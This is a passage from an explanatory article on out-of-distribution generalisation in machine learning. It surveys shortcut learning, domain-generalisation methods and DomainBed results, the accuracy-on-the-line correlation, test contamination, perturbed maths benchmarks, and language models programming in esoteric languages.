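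*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that, in a simplified theoretical setting, a network's output outside the training range quickly approaches a straight line in every direction from the origin. Suppose a network has learned y = x² almost perfectly on inputs from 0 to 10. At x = 10 the value is 100 and the slope is 20, so a network that continues along that slope predicts 300 for x = 20, where the correct value is 400. Continuing in a straight line does give the right fare for a taxi tariff that stays linear. The paper also proved that these networks can extrapolate a linear rule if the training inputs cover every direction.

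A similar bias explains why the network in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* learns to copy odd binary numbers but fails on even ones. Skalse gives no experiment, but the failure can be derived for a single-layer network. The output unit for the last digit adds a bias term to a weighted sum of the input digits, and writes 1 if the total is positive. If the bias term and all the weights start at zero, each training step on an odd number raises the bias term and the weight of every input digit that is 1, because the correct output is always 1. Nothing in the training data lowers them. For an even number, the last digit is 0 and contributes nothing to the sum, but the bias term is still positive, so the unit writes 1.

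Skalse adds that such a network also fails, for almost the same reason, on numbers outside its training range. If no training number has an eighth digit, the input for that digit is always 0 and its weight never changes, while training pushes the bias of the eighth output down. The network therefore drops the eighth digit from any larger number. A network that applies the same weights at every position has a more suitable inductive bias. With the same training data, it would avoid both errors because it would already have learned to copy a 0 and a 1 from the other digits.

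### Training on several sources

A single training source cannot show that a cue is unstable, so most remedies use several sources. Suppose the colour example has two training sources of equal size, and colour predicts the label correctly 95% of the time in one and 80% in the other.

Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) pools the data and minimises the average error. Colour is right 87.5% of the time in the pooled data, which is still better than 85%, so the model relies on colour.

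Worst-group training (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the error in the source where it is highest. Classifying by colour gives a 20% error in the worse source, while classifying by shape gives 15% in both, so the model switches to shape.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same predictor is best in every source. Shape passes this test, but colour fails because the best estimate of its reliability is 95% in one source and 80% in the other. Enforcing the condition exactly is difficult, so in practice IRM adds a penalty to the ordinary training error. For each source, the penalty measures how fast the error would change if all the model's outputs were scaled slightly up or down. A model that relies on colour is overconfident in one source or underconfident in the other, so rescaling its outputs would reduce its error in at least one source,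 and the penalty is positive.

With ideal data and training, the choice depends on how much colour varies between the two training sources:

| Colour is right in the two sources | Ordinary training | Worst-group training | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95% | colour | colour | colour |
| 95% and 90% | colour | colour | shape |
| 95% and 80% | colour | shape | shape |
| 95% and 60% | shape | shape | shape |

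The last row may be the most useful in practice, because ordinary training also gets it right when the data is varied enough. In the top row, no method can detect the problem. Zhao also notes that worst-group training needs group labels and cannot protect a group missing from the data, and that the penalty form of IRM is a heuristic that can be sensitive to scaling and optimisation.

Data augmentation needs only one source. It trains the model on altered copies of each example, such as cropped or flipped pictures. If every picture were recoloured at random, colour would predict the correct label half the time, so its log-odds would be zero and the model would have to use shape. This works in every row of the table, but somebody has to know beforehand that colour does not matter.

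If the developer also has unlabelled inputs from Q, they can try to reduce D. Domain-adversarial training learns features that are useful for the task but don't allow a second network to distinguish P from Q. Zhao points out that this can increase J by discarding information that the task needs. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) say in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that such alignment also becomes unreliable when there are few inputs from Q or when shortcuts dominate the training data. They assume that the relation between input and answer in Q is some blend of those in the training sources, and train for the worst blend. They report substantial gains over earlier methods in both situations. But if colour predicts the right answer 95% of the time in one source and 80% in another, no blend of the two can match a Q in which it does so only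 5% of the time.

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) uses a constructed example to show that low error on two training sources does not guarantee low error on a target. One classifier has errors of 1% and 4% on the training sources but 49% on the target, because it uses a variable that is almost free of noise in both sources and random in the target. A second classifier uses only the direct causes of the answer and has an error of 20% on all three. A third uses a consequence of the answer, produced by a mechanism that does not change, and has errors of 3% and 5% on the training sources and 4% on the target.

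The third classifier is a problem for the view that only causes are reliable. Fokoué (2026) argues in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* that OOD generalisation can't be guaranteed without causal structure, but one step of the proof treats any feature with a stable relation to the answer as causal. In the constructed case, the useful feature is an effect of the answer, and it predicts far better than the causes do. It matters there to know which mechanisms stay fixed, but this must still be assumed because data from the training sources can't establish it.

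### Do these methods beat ordinary training?

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of such methods, but had tested them on different data with different networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had co-written the 2019 paper that proposed IRM, built a common test called DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). DomainBed has seven image collections, each divided into several sources, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers use a method to train a network on all the sources but one, then test it on the one left out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks with nine methods and concluded that carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the best published results.

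The published version, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), covers fourteen methods and 58,000 networks. No method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one percentage point, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. The table shows accuracy in per cent. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features across sources, and the coloured digits are the Coloured MNIST set mentioned earlier.

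| Method | All seven collections | Coloured digits, tuned on training sources | Coloured digits, tuned on test source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| Worst-group training | 64.8 | 52.1 | 61.1 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 51.5 | 58.6 |

IRM was made for problems like the coloured digits, and the last column shows that it can help there. But the settings in that column were chosen using labelled data from the test source, which a real developer would not have. Without that data, the developer has to choose settings by their accuracy on the training sources, where relying on colour scores highest, and IRM's advantage almost disappears. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings.

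Ordinary training did well partly because of the network. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one added 3.7 points, while augmentation added 0.5. Both networks had been pretrained on ImageNet with augmentation, so they may have already gained some of its benefit. Network size thus mattered more than the choice of method, which fits a wider pattern of the two scores moving together.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also warn that a broad claim that a method does not help cannot be proved, because the result always depends on the experimental setting. Later results are mixed. On the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM, and 85.5% and 86.4% for the newer methods Fishr and SAGM. The newer methods' gains are modest, and the best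 figure is less than a percentage point above DomainBed's result for ordinary training.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports gains of 2 to 4 points for a new method on three of the DomainBed collections. However, ordinary training averages only 62.2% on one of these collections in that paper, compared with 85.5% in DomainBed, so the improvement is over a weak baseline. With the whole network fine-tuned and tested on photographs, the new method, ordinary training and IRM all scored about 95%.

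In the largest of these recent comparisons, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) went beyond still images and trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video with sound. They conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ordinary training. That is fair for judging sentiment, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%. But the improvement was not marginal for diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, where the best method scored 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%.

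Choosing a method is difficult, because the one that did best at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound came last on motor faults, below ordinary training. Even the best method on motor faults scored far below the 99.9% reached by a network trained on the target condition itself.

Yang and colleagues tried a different kind of remedy on models that answer questions about images. They started with questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had answered wrongly, and kept 124 cases in which a misleading feature, such as an umbrella held up in sunshine, had caused the error. All fifteen models they tested, none newer than early 2025, scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing. These scores make the models look worse than they are, because the questions were chosen from the mistakes of GPT-4o, one of the fifteen.

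The training experiment is more informative. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on synthetic pictures of many different shortcuts, then tested it on shortcuts absent from the fine-tuning data. Its accuracy rose from 35% to 78%, so it had learned something more general than a list of features to ignore. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points, presumably because the associations behind these shortcuts are usually helpful.

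Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest a simpler solution, in which anyone who needs to classify cartoons labels a small set of them. The theory of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues supports this. If a learner minimises an error that gives weight α to examples from Q and 1 − α to examples from P, that mixed error differs from the error on Q by at most (1 − α)(D + J). A larger α shrinks the contributions of D and J, which more data from P cannot reduce, but it also makes the learner depend more on a small sample. In the colour example, ten labelled pictures from the new setting would be enough to reveal the reversal, because colour has less than a one in 10,000 chance of being right in five or more of them.

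## How closely the two scores track each other

Researchers who measured accuracy on both P and Q for many image classifiers often found that they could predict one from the other to within one or two percentage points, although accuracy on P does not guarantee any particular accuracy on Q.

### Two rebuilt test sets

CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes. By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same test images for almost ten years, so they could no longer rely on Hoeffding's guarantee. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues therefore built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and hired online workers to label them under the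 original instructions. The new set, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 images.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Chance can't explain this, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Either the models had overfitted to the old test images, or the new images were harder.

The better models lost less accuracy on the new images. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, since they came from the most rounds of tuning on the old images. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to 1.7 extra points on the new one, and for ImageNet the figure was 1.1. The ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. A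 small difference in how people filtered photographs had lowered the best model's accuracy by about as much as the field had gained in five years.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same regularity under other kinds of shift. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to modern neural networks, and ran about 100,000 evaluations. Some of the test data was artificial, such as CIFAR-10 pictures with added fog, and some came from real applications. One set of models learned to classify land use from satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013, and was tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Another learned to identify animals in photographs from 243 automatic cameras, and was tested on photographs from 48 cameras in other places.

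A straight line through the raw accuracies works only over a limited range. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues fitted

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

which gives a negative accuracy for any model that scores below 18% on the old test. Miller and colleagues avoid this with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹. It converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The line is then

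Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) = slope × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + offset.

For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, this line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models (R² = 0.996). R² was 0.98 for the satellite images. For the animal photographs it was 0.88 among networks pretrained on ImageNet, but only 0.54 among networks trained from scratch.

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted the ImageNet line to 50 networks and reported a slope of 0.946 and an offset of −0.309. ResNet-152, a widely used network, scores 78.3% on ImageNet, which the probit transform converts to 0.782. Multiplying by 0.946 and subtracting 0.309 gives 0.431, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 66.7% on ImageNet-V2, close to the 67.0% that Recht and colleagues measured.

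| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, measured | Plain line | Probit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (best on the old test) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% | 43.9% |
| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 25.1% |

The probit line does well even on Fisher vectors, although Baek and colleagues fitted it only to neural networks.

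Miller and colleagues also varied the settings, the length of training and the amount of data for CIFAR-10 models. Training on anywhere from 1% to 80% of the data moved a model along the line but not off it. More data from P therefore improved both scores without changing the accuracy on Q that went with a given accuracy on P.

"Accuracy on the Line" also describes a simple case in which a line has to appear. Suppose each of two classes is a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. Its accuracy is Φ(d), where d is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary divided by the cloud's spread. In Q, that distance is multiplied by α and the spread by γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly parallel to the boundary, so this shift has little effect.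 Every classifier's d is therefore multiplied by about α/γ, which gives a straight line on the probit scale. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an accuracy of 95% becomes 87.5%.

### Height above the line

To separate gains on Q from those that simply come with better accuracy on P, Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on Q − accuracy on Q that the line predicts from accuracy on P.

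No training method had much effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 until 2021, when OpenAI introduced a family of models called CLIP. CLIP learns by matching 400 million web images to their accompanying text. It can then classify a photograph by comparing it with a written description of each class, without training on ImageNet's labels. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose 12 points on ImageNet-V2 and CLIP models lose 6. For a model that scores 75% on ImageNet, the line predicts 63% on ImageNet-V2, so a CLIP model with the same ImageNet score that gets 69% on ImageNet-V2 has an effective robustness of 6 points.

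Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of text in training, the use of text descriptions at test time, and the matching task. Earlier experiments had ruled out the number of images, because training on a random part of a dataset leaves effective robustness unchanged.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested the effect of training on text, using the original titles, descriptions and tags recovered for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. It compared models trained on these captions, using CLIP's method, with models trained on the class labels for the same photographs. Both groups fell roughly on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNet-V2 accuracy. The best caption-trained model scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNet-V2, where the line predicts 22.2%.

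They also did the reverse and removed the text from a more varied collection of 15 million captioned images. They trained a network first on the images alone, then with class labels that a simple word search had found in the captions. The network was about as accurate as a model trained the way CLIP was, without using a language model. Across the experiments, only changing the training images produced large gains in effective robustness. Text helped indirectly, because captioned images don't need labelling by hand, so developers can use a much wider range of them.

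This helps explain CLIP's result. Sketches and paintings are outside the training source of an ImageNet model, but the 400 million web images used to train CLIP presumably include many of both. The benefit also depends on the task. Miller and colleagues found that CLIP's features gave no clear advantage over the linear trend on satellite images, possibly because such images are rare on the web.

Effective robustness can be misleading if it is reported without the two accuracies behind it. Suppose we replace a random half of PNASNet's answers with guesses. Its accuracy falls to about 41% on ImageNet and 36% on ImageNet-V2. The line predicts only 30% on ImageNet-V2 for a model with that ImageNet accuracy, so PNASNet's effective robustness is now almost 6 points, about the same as CLIP's, even though it does worse on both tests than before. Miller and colleagues point out this trick themselves.

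### Estimating accuracy without labels

Fitting the line normally requires labelled examples from Q, but Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate it without them for neural networks. They measured how often two networks give the same answer, which requires no labels, and plotted this agreement on Q against agreement on P. Where accuracies fell on a line, agreements did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and offset.

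A developer can therefore fit the line to agreements and apply it to a network's accuracy on P. For ImageNet-V2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an offset of −0.274. It predicts an accuracy of 68.7% for ResNet-152, while Recht and colleagues measured 67.0%. The full method's average error was at most 2 percentage points on datasets where the agreements fell on a line. If the agreements are scattered, the developer knows not to trust the estimate.

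The reason this works is unclear. Accuracies of older methods such as random forests also fall on the line, but the rates at which these models agree with each other follow a different line. The method also can't detect a shortcut that all the networks share. In the earlier example of pictures sorted by colour and shape, networks that all relied on colour would agree as often in the new setting as in training. The method would predict little or no loss, but their accuracy would fall from 95% to 5%.

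### Where the line breaks

Camelyon17 is a dataset of tissue images for testing tumour detection. Miller and colleagues trained models on images from three hospitals and tested them on a fourth, where the staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored from 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on the new one. The R² between the two scores was 0.40. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not raise it, so random variation in training was not the main cause of the weak correlation.

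Randomly varying the colours of the training images to imitate differences in staining raised R² to 0.77. Another possible reason for the scatter is that the 85,054 test images come from only ten slides, so many of them are alike. Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10 by filling a test set with altered copies of a few pictures, and the scores then followed the line much less closely.

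Similar images can also distort the score on P. An early version of the animal dataset split photographs randomly between training and testing. The cameras shoot in bursts, so nearly identical frames ended up in both sets. Pretrained networks then all scored well on the familiar cameras, but their scores on new ones varied widely.

Some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 also weaken the correlation. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to every pixel, R² was only 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as real pictures, R² was 0.93. This fits their model of round clouds, where the shift affects every classifier equally because the spread grows by the same factor in all directions. If the spread grows more in some directions than in others, two classifiers that are equally accurate on P can lose different amounts of accuracy.

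The two scores can even move in opposite directions. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) found many individual images on which better models do worse. In one photograph of a Dalmatian, for example, only the stronger models detect a football, which leads them away from the right answer. To collect such images, the researchers started with a large set in the CIFAR-10 classes and kept those that a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified correctly, to exclude wrong labels. They then chose the 100 images in each class on which accuracy fell most as networks improved overall. On the resulting set, CIFAR-10-Neg, accuracy fell by about 20 points as networks improved from 60% to 80% on CIFAR-10.

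The researchers picked the pictures for this property, so the result shows that such a test source can exist, but not that it is common. The pattern also held for a type of network that they had not used to select the pictures. It disappeared in networks pretrained on ImageNet, which improved on both sets together.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found a reversal without picking images one by one. They used satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the label, and gave many training images wrong labels. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher accuracy on P went with lower accuracy on Q. The correlation was positive when the labels were correct, and positive but weaker when networks did not fit all the wrong labels.

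Their explanation is that a network can fit a wrong label only by using features unrelated to the task. Each of these nuisance features has a small weight and does little harm on P, but a shift can move many of them at once. Suppose a correct answer has a margin of 1, and the shift moves each nuisance feature by 0.5 in the harmful direction. If each has a weight of 0.01, a hundred of them reduce the margin to 0.5, while four hundred reduce it to −1 and make the answer wrong. More training data can make this worse, because at the same rate of labelling errors there are more wrong labels to memorise. In an artificial version of the problem, more data always improved accuracy on P, but it reduced accuracy on Q whenever some labels were wrong.

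### How unfamiliar were the tests?

The line may hold so often because many OOD tests are close to the training data. Li and colleagues' study of crystals supports this, since most of the test materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. They measured coverage by reducing the features that a model uses to describe materials to a two-dimensional map, then estimating how densely the training materials filled the area around each test material.

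When Li and colleagues left magnesium out of the training data, 76% of the magnesium compounds still fell in areas that the data covered well. When they left out oxygen, 87% of the oxygen compounds fell outside such areas, and the model explained almost none of the variation among these. For the few oxygen compounds inside, it explained over 90%. Earlier work had presented success on materials with five or more elements, after training on simpler ones, as an emergent ability of large models. They found that 92% of these materials were in well-covered areas, and the model's error on them was lower than on a random test split.

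The models' OOD ranking closely followed their ID ranking where coverage was good, as in the tests that left out a crystal symmetry, but not in those that left out hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen. In the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million hydrogen-free materials kept reducing the ID error but made the error on hydrogen compounds five times as large.

A tight correlation may therefore be a sign that a test was barely OOD. ImageNet-V2 is a likely example, because its photographs come from the same website as the originals and from a similar period. If a test is barely OOD, the two scores measure much the same ability on easier and harder images, so their correlation is weak evidence about inputs that the training data doesn't cover. But a tight correlation doesn't prove that the shift was small, because in the model of round clouds a large shift of the right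 form also produces a line. The maps are also imperfect, since they depend on the features chosen and predictions for some materials in dense areas still had large errors.

### Language models and reworded prompts

These image experiments used network types from 2022 or earlier. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) report a similar relation between accuracy and consistency for more recent language models. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging film reviews to answering graduate-level science questions. Each question came in 24 versions, with changes such as a paraphrase, different worked examples in the prompt or a random string of characters. A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24.

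Average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On film reviews, where every model was 95% to 97% accurate, consistency ranged from 81% to 94%. If a model had an independent 96% chance of being right on each version of a question, it would get all 24 versions right only 38% of the time. The models' errors must therefore be concentrated in a few difficult questions.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues infer that models become robust as they master a task, and suggest that researchers may not need to measure robustness separately so often. These conclusions go too far if applied to OOD generalisation, because a reworded film review still comes from the same dataset. They also tested only open models, and left adversarial attacks and changes of meaning for later work.

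The 92.4% figure also comes from pooling easy and hard datasets, whereas Miller and colleagues compared models on one task at a time. Within a single dataset, accuracy can predict consistency poorly. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

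## Testing language models beyond their training data

A tester usually can't tell whether a question is common, rare or missing in a language model's pretraining text, because that text contains trillions of tokens and most developers do not publish it. With ImageNet, by contrast, anyone can check whether the dataset contains sketches.

A test question may even appear word for word in the training data, with its answer. This is called test contamination, and it means that the model is tested on training examples instead of new ones. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, cite a 2024 comparison between GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school mathematics problems, and a similar set free of contamination. Some models scored up to 8% higher on the public problems. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, found a similar pattern with AIME, an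 American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, which suggests that the 2025 problems were easier, but the models did worse. One explanation is that the 2024 problems were in the training data.

Researchers work around this problem by changing a familiar task in a controlled way, or by training a small model on data they generated themselves. Training a small model can show exactly how it responds to a known shift in the data, but a model thousands of times larger may respond differently.

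### Familiar problems with new numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates for *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The solution steps stay the same, so a model that has learned the method should score about the same on the new versions. The researchers reported a consistent drop in scores across 25 models. In a separate test, accuracy fell by up to 65% when they added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. They concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

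The evidence from the new names and numbers is weaker than it looked. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models, all open and with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and used a statistical test that accounted for versions of the same problem being related. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant difference, and at the 5% level about one would do so by chance. So few did partly because the number of original problems is small. With 100 test questions, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of almost 14 points. Comparing each problem with its own versions narrows this margin, but a drop of a few points is still hard to detect.

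The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals. When Długosz and colleagues corrected for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. In Microsoft's small model phi-2, the effect disappeared when the model wrote a short Python function instead of doing the arithmetic itself, which suggests that it had trouble with calculation rather than with working out what to calculate. For two other models, the researchers found no explanation except memorised patterns.

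A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real. The fact that so many models' scores fell does not show that the drop is real, because the models all answered the same problems, and a batch of slightly harder versions would have lowered every score. Długosz and colleagues did not repeat the test with the added clause.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested somewhat newer models on 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with heavily altered versions counting for more. OpenAI's o4-mini is a reasoning model, trained to work through intermediate steps before answering.

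| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Reworded | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Irrelevant sentences added | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Padded with extra material | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions added | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

Irrelevant sentences still hurt GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, but made almost no difference to o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. This test differs from the earlier one because Golsefid checked that the added sentences were irrelevant, while the clauses in *GSM-Symbolic* were meant to look relevant. A careful solver might reasonably use such a clause, so the 65% drop probably reflects both distraction and defensible readings of the question.

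One failure persisted in the stronger models. Golsefid rewrote some problems to rest on an impossible premise, like a boy with five marbles giving away eight. The three larger models pointed out the impossibility in only 7% to 8% of cases and otherwise calculated a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four at mathematics, pointed it out in 47%. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have encouraged them to calculate one, but with the same prompt all four models identified missing information more than 90% of the time. A likely cause is that the models learned to always calculate an answer, since nearly every textbook problem has one. Golsefid tested no models newer than 2025, so the result may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

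For the two strongest models, the first four rows of the table broadly fit the link Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found between mastery and consistency. But a model can be consistent under every change that doesn't affect the answer and still fail to detect a change that removes it.

### Small models with known training data

A tester who generates the training data can measure how far each test case lies from it. Voigt and colleagues could do this with their roughly 7 million arithmetic programs. Their models had to reconstruct each program from 1,000 input-output pairs. The researchers drew three training sets of a million programs, chosen for variety in structure (how the code is built), in behaviour (the shape of the program's graph), or in both. They drew three test sets in the same ways. Any program could occur in any set, so the sets differed only in how often each program occurred.

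The table gives pass@1, the percentage of tasks solved at the first attempt.

| Training set varied in | Test set varied in both | Test set varied in behaviour | Test set varied in structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Behaviour | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Both | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |

The rise from about 10% to about 19% mentioned earlier is the difference between the last two rows in the first column. The gain over training for varied structure is smaller, about four points. The model trained for varied behaviour has the best score in the table when tested on the same source. A developer who looked only at in-distribution scores would choose that model, but its accuracy falls by two-thirds on either of the other test sets.

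Outside the support, performance depended on whether the structure or the behaviour was unfamiliar. For unfamiliar structures, pass@1 fell from 18.8% to 13.0%, which is the drop of over 30% mentioned earlier. For behaviour, pass@1 was 13.1% both inside and outside the training region. The model could therefore fit graphs of a shape it had never trained on, as long as they required a familiar kind of code. The out-of-distribution tasks it solved were on average closer to a training example than those it failed.

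Larger models did better everywhere, but the gap for unfamiliar structures grew, and each further equal gain in accuracy took several times more computation. Voigt and colleagues conclude that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has a basic bottleneck. They also suggest that high scores on popular coding tests often reflect only interpolation between very densely packed training examples. Their experiment can't establish either claim for large models, because their biggest network had eight layers and trained for at most a day on one graphics card. It also wrote each program in one go, without intermediate reasoning, and the researchers say that reasoning models remain to be tested.

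### When variety produces a rule

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, also trained small models from scratch and looked inside them to see whether they had learned a rule. A typical task shows one complete example and then an unfinished one, such as "red blue red, sun moon". The complete example has the pattern ABA, so the right continuation is "sun". If it were "red blue blue", which has the pattern ABB, the right continuation would be "moon".

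Li and Webb then built some training sets that allowed a shortcut. Half of the words appeared only in the A position and the other half only in the B position. A model could learn word by word that an example ending in "red" means "repeat the first word of the unfinished one", without detecting which words match. For the test, they reversed the roles, so that every A word became a B word. The rule still works after the reversal, but the learned associations give the wrong answer.

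The models scored near the maximum on new examples from the training source, whether or not the shortcut was available. With a vocabulary of 100 words, models trained with the shortcut failed the reversed test, while those trained without the shortcut passed. Models with larger vocabularies passed even when the shortcut worked for every word in training.

The reason is probably that the shortcut has to store a separate association for each word, while the rule is the same for all of them, so with a large vocabulary the rule takes less storage. This qualifies the earlier example of pictures sorted by colour and shape, where more data strengthened the shortcut because it was as simple as the proper rule and more reliable in training. Here both solutions fit the training data perfectly, and greater variety meant the shortcut had to store more.

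Li and Webb checked the mechanism directly by altering a model's internal activity at the last word of the example. They replaced the average pattern for an A with the average pattern for a B. If the model represents the roles themselves, its answer should switch to the one the other rule gives. They measured how often the answer switched in models that had just reached 95% accuracy.

| What varied | Less variety | Answers switched | More variety | Answers switched |
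|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | about 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words | nearly 100% |
| Rules (100 words) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

Variety was not strictly necessary, since models with small vocabularies eventually developed the same mechanism if training continued long after their accuracy had levelled off. The network design mattered little, as the mechanism also appeared in transformers without features that seemed useful for it, and even in a plain multilayer network without attention. In this task, at least, whether the model learned the rule depended on the data, which is some evidence that the transformer design does not cause every failure to generalise.

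Li and Webb chose this task because earlier research had found related mechanisms in large pretrained models. But their small models applied the rule differently from the large ones, and the task has at most ten rules. It is plausible that varied web text has the same effect on a frontier model, but these experiments don't test that.

### Programming in rare languages

Sharma and Chopra wanted tasks that a frontier model can certainly solve in a familiar form, so they wrote 80 short programming problems, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript, which serve as the in-distribution reference. The models then had to solve the same problems in five esoteric languages, which programmers invented as jokes or puzzles. All five can express any algorithm that Python can.

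Brainfuck, for example, has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the values in them by one. To add two numbers, a program has to repeatedly subtract one from the first cell and add one to the second until the first reaches zero. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, listed 684,596 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays.

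Each model received the language's documentation, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests. Accuracy in the esoteric languages ranged from 0% to 11%. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points. No model solved any problem outside the easiest quarter, and every model scored zero in Whitespace, a language in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Sharma and Chopra took the lack of improvement over eight attempts as evidence of a real ceiling on capability.

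A follow-up from the same laboratory removed most of that ceiling. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models a workspace where they could save files and run programs as often as they liked, with up to three submissions per problem. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, took part in both studies, so its results on Brainfuck can be compared:

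| What GPT-5.4 could do | Brainfuck problems solved (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Write one program from the documentation | 2 |
| Revise it up to five times after seeing the errors | 5 |
| Run code freely, but write Brainfuck by hand | 29 |
| Run code freely and write in any language | 79 |

In the last case, the model mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code, and it reused parts of them from one problem to the next, though nobody had suggested this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did the same, and on one early problem it switched to Python after a program it had written directly in Brainfuck failed. A Python program can name each memory cell and track the pointer's position, which are the things that go wrong when Brainfuck is written directly. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for GPT-5.4.

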